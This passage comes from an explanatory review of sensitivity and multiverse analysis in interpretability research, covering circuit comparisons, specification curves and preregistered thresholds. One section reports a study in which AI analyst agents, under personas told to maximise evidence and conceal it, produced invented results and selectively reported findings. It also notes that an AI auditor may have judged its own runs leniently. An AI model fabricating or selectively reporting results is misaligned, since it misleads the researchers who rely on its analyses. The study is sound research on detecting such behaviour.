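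The transfer was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits found on the two more common bands were right on 71.7% of the rarer words, while circuits found on those rarer words averaged about 83% on their own band. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because circuits for rarer words kept more connections. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency ranged from 94% to 99% for the three bands matched by word length, and circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

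To check that their test could detect a real difference, the researchers built a task with two known mechanisms, in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers and, before searching for circuits, kept the six in which ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%.

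### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits can be interchangeable. Mahale addresses this finding and concludes that the circuits in the GPT-2 grid are not interchangeable.

| | *Explanation Multiplicity* | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Seven analyst choices | Word frequency and the sample of words |
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
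| Main task | Indirect object identification | Copying a repeated sequence |
| Accuracy of the circuits | From 51% at the smallest size to 95% at larger ones | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters |
| Main test of function | Whether two circuits get the same examples right | Whether a circuit's connections help on other inputs |

Mahale's test uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

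κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples by chance, and κ is zero. If they make exactly the same errors, κ is 1. The circuits in Mahale's grid agreed on 60% of examples, but κ was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

Makou and colleagues also computed kappa, in an appendix. In models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for circuits from different bands. The two studies' kappa results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Mahale takes a kappa near zero as evidence of different mechanisms, while Makou and colleagues take it as a sign that errors vary from one search to the next.

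A low κ is consistent with both readings. If a model had one mechanism and each search dropped a few useful connections at random, each circuit would make a few errors of its own, and κ would be near zero even though all the circuits came from the same mechanism. Also, the smallest circuits in Mahale's grid were right only 51% of the time. If the score compares the two names, that is little better than guessing, so disagreement between these circuits is poor evidence about circuits that work well.

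High transfer is also ambiguous, because two mechanisms that both copied correctly would transfer well and could look like one. This problem doesn't arise in the task with two known mechanisms, where the rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one must fail on the other. Makou and colleagues have some evidence from patching against there being two copying mechanisms. They replaced the full model's activation for a word from one band with its activation for a word from another, and in models above 70 million parameters the output followed the new word at least 94% of the time. Patching within a band did no better. This suggests that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but the test doesn't compare the circuits themselves.

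Both conclusions may be correct for the cases they cover. Repeating one method on new samples may give interchangeable versions of a circuit, while changing the ablation method or metric may select circuits that do different things. A fair comparison would take circuits found under different specifications, match them for size, keep only those that recover most of the model's accuracy, and apply both tests to them.

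### When several explanations are correct

A circuit that reproduces a network perfectly may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be checked. One network computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced this network perfectly. A search in the other direction, from a proposed algorithm to the neurons that might carry it out, found 159 perfect mappings. The paper also reports 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

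All 85 XOR circuits give the same output for every input, so testing transfer or agreement on individual examples could not distinguish them. Each is sufficient for the task, but there is no support for calling any one of them "the circuit for the task".

The counts don't carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could rule a circuit out. A language model has vastly more inputs, but also vastly more subsets to consider. Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their data directly support two explanations: the search is unstable, and several small circuits can do the same job. Whether the model also contains independent pathways for the task remains open, and they suggest that targeted ablation of several circuits could test this.

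### Overlap that comes from breaking ties

The rule for comparing circuits can matter as much as the rule for finding them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models had much in common when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but little when compared by groups of connections, where the overlap was sometimes hardly greater than random circuits would show.

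Much of the overlap in heads came from ties, because many heads had equal scores and the selection rule always broke ties in the same order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. In an invented example, each model's circuit has ten heads. Four score high enough to be selected outright, with none in common between the models, and the same 60 other heads tie for the remaining six places in both. A fixed order picks the same six heads for both models, so the circuits share six heads out of ten. If ties are broken at random, separately for each model, the circuits share an average of 6 × 6/60 = 0.6 heads.

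In the same study, Sheng and Fu also ranked several ways of training the model by the size of the resulting circuits, and this coarser claim held up better. For the most compact type of circuit, the ranking was the same across repeated searches. For two broader types, it was the same whether they treated the parts of an attention head that determine where it attends as one unit or two. They varied these factors separately instead of running a full grid, so they did not test whether the ranking holds when several change together.

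### A conclusion that held across 72 settings

Grids can also confirm a result. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, used one to check the conclusion that a common way to count the dimensions of a model's activations depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The argument starts from the fact that an engineer can rotate a network's activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. A measurement that describes the model should therefore stay the same too.

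The method in question, column-permutation parallel analysis, works in three steps:

1. Measure the variance of the activations along each of their principal directions, the directions in which they vary most.
2. Shuffle the values of each coordinate separately across tokens, which breaks the correlations between coordinates, and measure the variances again. Repeat this 50 times.
3. Starting with the largest, keep each component whose original variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, and stop at the first that fails.

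Rotation changes the variances in step 2 but not those in step 1. Suppose all the variation lies in one direction, with a variance of 4. If this direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance at 4. The original variance doesn't exceed the shuffled one, so the method counts no components. After a rotation of 45 degrees, two coordinates each have a variance of 2 and are perfectly correlated. Shuffling breaks the correlation, and with many tokens the largest variance falls to only slightly more than 2. The original 4 exceeds this, so the method now counts one component.

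Karasan tested five models on three collections of documents, with five rotations per model. The component count was part of a procedure for deciding whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of texts and the decision for 26%. In a control on four of the models, changing only the random seed for the shuffles changed the count for a median of 6% of texts and did not change any of 1,200 decisions.

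The grid crossed the number of shuffles (50, 100 or 200), the percentile (90th, 95th or 99th), two rules for when to stop counting, and four ways of choosing or combining layers, giving 72 settings. Rotation changed the count for 87% of texts at the baseline and for between 86% and 99% across the grid, so an analyst could not have avoided the problem by choosing a different setting from the grid.

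Part of this stability was predictable, because using more shuffles makes the estimate of each set of shuffled variances more precise but doesn't make the sets for two coordinate systems equal. The measure is also strict, because it counts a change of even one component as a disagreement. In the main experiment, the median change was two components, while a typical count was 39.

The grid's most important omission is that it did not vary the rotation. Karasan designed the grid after the main experiment and ran it on four combinations of model and documents, with one fixed rotation and the same 100 texts for each. All 72 settings therefore share any peculiarities of those four rotations and those texts. The main experiment partly fills this gap. It used five rotations per model, though only at the baseline setting, and found that the component count changed for 59% to 100% of texts. The grid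 also tracked only the component count, so it is unknown whether rotation would change as many decisions at the other 71 settings.

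## Reporting the analysis and checking someone else's

Readers can check a sensitivity analysis only if the analyst publishes more than a summary. A useful minimum, from *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is that a multiverse report gives the results of all its analyses in similar detail. A report that details the main result and then only remarks that other settings gave similar results does not meet this minimum.

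### What to publish

- **The list of choices**, with a source for every value and a reason for every excluded combination.
- **A curve for each numerical choice**, with confidence intervals, the control at the same settings, and a mark at the baseline.
- **A heat map for each pair of choices that interact**, with the estimate printed in each cell and an outline around the baseline.
- **A count of failed and discarded runs**, broken down by setting. A single total would hide differences like those between the metrics in Mahale's grid.
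- **The raw results**, with one row per specification.

A few rows for the invented steering grid might look like this. The last row is an extra run outside the original grid.

| Layer | Strength | Effect | 95% interval | Status | Supported neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (baseline) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 | Supported | 4 of 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | Supported | 2 of 4 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.29 | Supported | 0 of 2 |
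| 8 | 8 | −0.21 | −0.31 to −0.11 | Reversed | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | 16 | None | None | Discarded, text not fluent | Not applicable |

A full table also needs the seed, the number of independent units and, for circuits, the number of connections. With the full table, a reader who rejects one ablation method can delete the rows that use it and recompute every summary.

Short and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the specifications are in practice, since results may agree only because different settings produced nearly the same data. For a circuit grid, the analyst could report how much the circuits overlap. For a patching grid, she could correlate the effects of individual prompts under different specifications.

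### Building and reading a specification curve

The specification curve is a common figure for a large grid. To build one, the analyst:

1. Sorts all specifications by their estimates.
2. Plots the estimates from left to right with their intervals and a line at zero.
3. Adds a panel underneath with one row for each value of each choice, and puts a dot below every specification that uses that value.
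4. Marks the baseline in both panels.

The upper panel shows the range of estimates and how many are supported. In the lower panel, if the dots in a row gather at one end, that row's value is associated with large or small estimates. For example, Hall and colleagues point out that every negative estimate in the hurricane multiverse came from specifications that left out the two deadliest hurricanes.

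The lower panel becomes unreadable in large grids. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, put the limit at about 200 to 300 estimates. Simonsohn and colleagues had 1,728, so they plotted the 50 lowest, the 50 highest and 200 random ones from the rest. This keeps the extremes but shows only 12% of the estimates between them. A purely random sample can miss the extremes. When Krähmer and Young drew 150 of 1,024 simulated specifications, the largest estimate in the sample was about 8, but the true maximum was 10. A sample of that size has a 15% chance of including any particular specification.

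A proposed "multiverse plot" shows the distribution of all estimates, divided into segments. Shading below each segment shows how often its specifications use each option, and a regression estimates the average change in the estimate from switching options. This works for millions of specifications, but the averages can hide interactions, because the effects of a switch can cancel when they are positive in some specifications and negative in others.

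A specification curve also hides which specifications are neighbours, because it sorts them by result. On the steering grid, the isolated effect of 0.19 at layer 24 and strength 8 ties for sixth place among the 30 estimates. On the curve, it sits next to the effect at layer 20 and strength 1, which belongs to the stable region, and looks just as well supported. Its neighbours on the grid, with effects of 0.02 and −0.04, are near the other end of the curve. A reader would count 13 supported specifications and could not easily tell that 12 of them are connected on the grid and one is isolated.

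A heat map avoids this problem for two choices because it arranges the cells by setting. For more choices, Hall and colleagues describe an outcome matrix, whose rows and columns branch into combinations of settings. Some neighbours still end up far apart, depending on which choice the analyst puts at the top of each branch. Sorting a specification curve by setting instead of by estimate also helps, but it still separates some neighbours. The column of supported neighbours in the raw results is the most reliable remedy, and it works for any number of choices.

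*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) proposes computing distances between specifications from their statistical results. Two specifications with very different settings can therefore be close together, so these distances don't show whether a small change of setting preserves the result.

Hall and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability". Support in 13 of 30 cells does not mean the claim has a 43% chance of being true, because the analyst chose how many strengths and layers to include, and the cells share prompts and computation.

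### Matching the wording to the pattern

The abstract should make no broader claim than the grid supports. The table gives suitable wording for six patterns, with invented results.

| Pattern | Wording it permits | Wording it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Wide region containing the baseline | "Steering increased the behaviour at layers 12 to 20 and strengths 0.5 to 4." | "Steering works whatever the layer or strength." |
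| Narrow region | "We found the effect at layer 16 for strengths 1 to 2, but not at layers 12 or 20." | "Steering the middle layers increases the behaviour." |
| Support at one setting only | "The effect appeared at one of 30 settings and needs testing on new prompts." | "Steering increases the behaviour." |
| Reversal at an extreme | "The effect was positive at strengths 0.5 to 4. It reversed at strength 8 in layer 8, where the text was no longer fluent." | "Strong steering suppresses the behaviour." |
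| Reversal inside the ordinary range | "The effect was positive with mean ablation and negative with resampling." | Any direction without the ablation method |
| Mostly undetermined results | "At most settings, the data were compatible with an effect in either direction." | "The absence of an effect is robust." |

If a wide region exists but excludes the baseline, the main result has failed the sensitivity analysis. The analyst should report that before describing the region, and should not move the baseline into it without disclosing the change.

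The third row does not apply when the setting is a single head or connection, because the ones around it are unrelated components.

When results are mostly undetermined, an analyst who claims that any effect is negligible has to state in advance the smallest effect that would matter and show that the intervals exclude it. It isn't enough for the intervals to contain zero. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12 rules out an effect of 0.15, but not one of 0.10.

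### Bars fixed in advance

Analysts can also guard against bias by setting a numerical threshold before the analysis, such as the tentative Jaccard index of 0.8 for a stable circuit. McCann set four thresholds for a complete explanation of a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets, then applied them to four more copies of the model trained from different seeds (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026).

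| What the bar tests | Threshold | Original model | Four other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between the model's answers and the correct ones | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019, three pass |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights between explanation and model | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
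| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as the row above |

The original model missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reports this as a near-miss instead of loosening the threshold. McCann also acknowledges that the model's other three passes are trivial. The explanation was the trained model itself, slightly rewritten and with its parts labelled, so the weights had to match. The predictions came from integrated gradients, a method that reproduces the effect of mean ablation by construction. Only the other copies of the model could have failed these three thresholds.

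The thresholds stayed fixed, but McCann changed other parts of the original plan. McCann replaced the planned prediction method, which gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59, with integrated gradients. McCann also replaced a planned training penalty because it would have kept the model's error at about ten times the first threshold. The paper discloses both changes and gives technical reasons. These changes show why a plan has to fix the measurement as well as the threshold.

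It should also include a wrong explanation or a damaged model that the bar ought to reject. McCann averaged together some of the output weights for nesting depth, and the divergence rose to 0.226, or 977 times the intact model's value on the same sample. The intact model's value was 0.000232, which is 2.3 times the threshold instead of 1.74 times, so how narrowly it missed the threshold depended on the data. Without a test like this, a result can pass the bar only because the method forces agreement, as can happen under Mahale's rule for filed claims.

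A result that passes a threshold at the baseline settings may fail it at a neighboring setting. The analyst should therefore compute the score over the whole grid and publish the scores as well as which ones passed. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, 0.79 fails and 0.81 passes even though the two results are almost the same.

### Checking a paper that shows one setting

Many papers report one layer, one threshold or one strength. A reader can check such a result as follows:

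1. Write down the claim and every setting behind it. Settings that the paper leaves out become questions for its authors.
2. Find out how the authors chose the setting. If they searched for it, the full curve already exists and they can share it at little cost. Ask how many settings they tried, and whether they chose and tested on the same prompts.
3. Check whether the setting is near an end of its range, where the outcome may be forced.
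4. Check that the interval treats the right units as independent, for example templates instead of prompts.
5. If the model's weights are public, rerun the experiment at a few well-chosen settings.

| The paper shows | Ask for | Most informative reruns |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | The effect at every layer, and the rule for choosing one | The same layer on new prompts, an adjacent layer, and a random intervention of the same size |
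| One threshold | Circuit size and faithfulness at every threshold tried | The same threshold on new prompts, half or double the threshold, and a random circuit of the same size |
| One strength | The effect and text quality at every strength, as a fraction of the activation's length | The same strength on new prompts, half the strength, and a random vector of the same length |

In each row, the new prompts test whether the result was luck, the changed setting tests whether it holds only at the reported setting, and the control tests whether the setting alone produces the effect. If the effect disappears on new prompts, the reader can skip the other two checks. If a paper had reported only the 0.19 at layer 24 and strength 8 of the steering grid, a reader who halved the strength would have found 0.02. The same check at layer 16 and strength 1 gives 0.15, which still supports the effect.

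When the three reruns agree with the paper, the next most useful rerun changes a setting with no natural order, such as the metric or ablation method. The alternative should still answer the same question.

Appendices often contain a sentence such as "our results are robust to hyperparameters". At most, readers learn from this that the authors changed some settings and were satisfied with the results. They don't learn which settings the authors changed, how far, or whether they changed any two together. "Robust" may also refer to a different outcome from the one in the abstract, such as a model's accuracy when the claim is about a particular head. Short and colleagues cite a review of such footnotes in sociology, which found that authors often chose their checks unsystematically and without clear justification. Adding a table of estimates and intervals would make the sentence much more informative,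 though only for the settings in the table.

### AI analysts and selective reporting

Analysing one dataset in many ways used to take a lot of work. In one project, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same task and two others, one based on a trial of AI coding assistance and one on US election surveys. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the remaining choices itself.

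The experiment crossed the three datasets with four language models and five personas. The personas were prompts that gave the agent different attitudes to the hypothesis. Another AI agent read each transcript and rejected runs with invented results or invalid methods. 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed.

Agents given the same data reached opposite conclusions. On the election surveys, even the estimates that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one. The choice of model also affected the conclusions, especially on the referee and coding data.

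The gap of 34 to 66 points comes from extreme instructions. The strongest persona's instructions were to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in the report. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The audit rejected 57% of runs with the strongest persona and 23% with the neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

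Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of each other model's runs. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or it may have been lenient towards work like its own. All four models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

Selective reporting can happen without an extreme persona. If 20% of an agent's analyses of a dataset support a claim, ten independent runs have a 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89% chance of producing at least one that does. The report of that run would not mention the other nine. The same applies to an agent that chooses layers, thresholds and ablation methods. Bertran and colleagues therefore want every AI-generated analysis to come with its exact prompts and a multiverse-style report. That disclosure should also include the number of runs.

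Readers can use the same agents to check a paper. Bertran and colleagues gave the agents one human team's published method from the referee project and let them fill in the details it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices hardly mattered in that case. An interpretability reader could give a paper's methods section to several agents and compare the circuits they find. Close agreement would suggest that the unstated choices matter little, but it wouldn't prove it, because agents built on similar models may fill the gaps in the same way.

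### What a multiverse is good for

Researchers disagree about how much a large grid can establish. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Young and Cumberworth, argues in favour of large grids because every statistical result depends on many choices, and a multiverse shows how far the conclusion depends on the evidence rather than on those choices. Krähmer and Young add that a multiverse helps researchers focus their debate on the choices that matter. In the hurricane data, the estimate depends heavily on the treatment of outliers and hardly at all on the measure of a name's femininity.

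The sceptical case comes partly from people who helped develop the method. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider it most useful for criticism, because it shows that researchers could reasonably have reported something else. Gelman also co-wrote the 2016 paper that named the method and used it mainly for criticism.

Rohrer and colleagues accept that a multiverse can also persuade. Rohrer used one to argue that birth order has little effect on personality, and nearly all specifications agreed for almost every trait. But a multiverse doesn't persuade readers who dispute the list of specifications. One team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Another team made different choices with the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between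 social media use and girls' well-being. Authors can also leave out a multiverse that doesn't support their conclusion, just as they can with a single analysis.

Rohrer and colleagues are most doubtful about using a multiverse to decide what is true. They cite the sociologist Katrin Auspurg, who reanalyzed a multiverse that had reported large variability in political science results. Once Auspurg settled on one quantity to estimate, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variability. Sorting specifications by whether they are equivalent should prevent this, but Rohrer and colleagues expect researchers to be unsure how to classify many of them. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of showing people an AI analyst's alternative paths, likewise warns that too many or poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects.

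The two sides agree more than this suggests. Short and colleagues also reject the idea that the most frequent result is the most likely to be correct, and Krähmer and Young say that being unusual doesn't make an estimate less true. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the method to three cases in computational social science, recommends the method for understanding uncertainty, not eliminating it. It adds that, ideally, independent experts would check the list before anyone runs the analysis.

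Some of these disputes are easier to settle in experiments on model internals than in most social science, because an analyst can generate new prompts, add a random control or test a method on a network whose mechanism she already knows. However, mixing different questions in one grid is just as serious a problem, since zero ablation and resampling can give different answers that are both correct. The sceptics' objections are therefore a good reason not to count the results in a grid as votes, but a weaker reason not to use them to map where an effect holds.

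In a blog post about the paper, Hullman asks what will happen when AI can produce a multiverse for any submitted paper, which she says it nearly can already. Reviewers might learn more from each paper, or they might reject innovative work in favour of safe, incremental results. She warns that unless people think more about which alternatives belong in a multiverse and how to interpret them, these checks would test at scale whether results agree with questionable rules of thumb.
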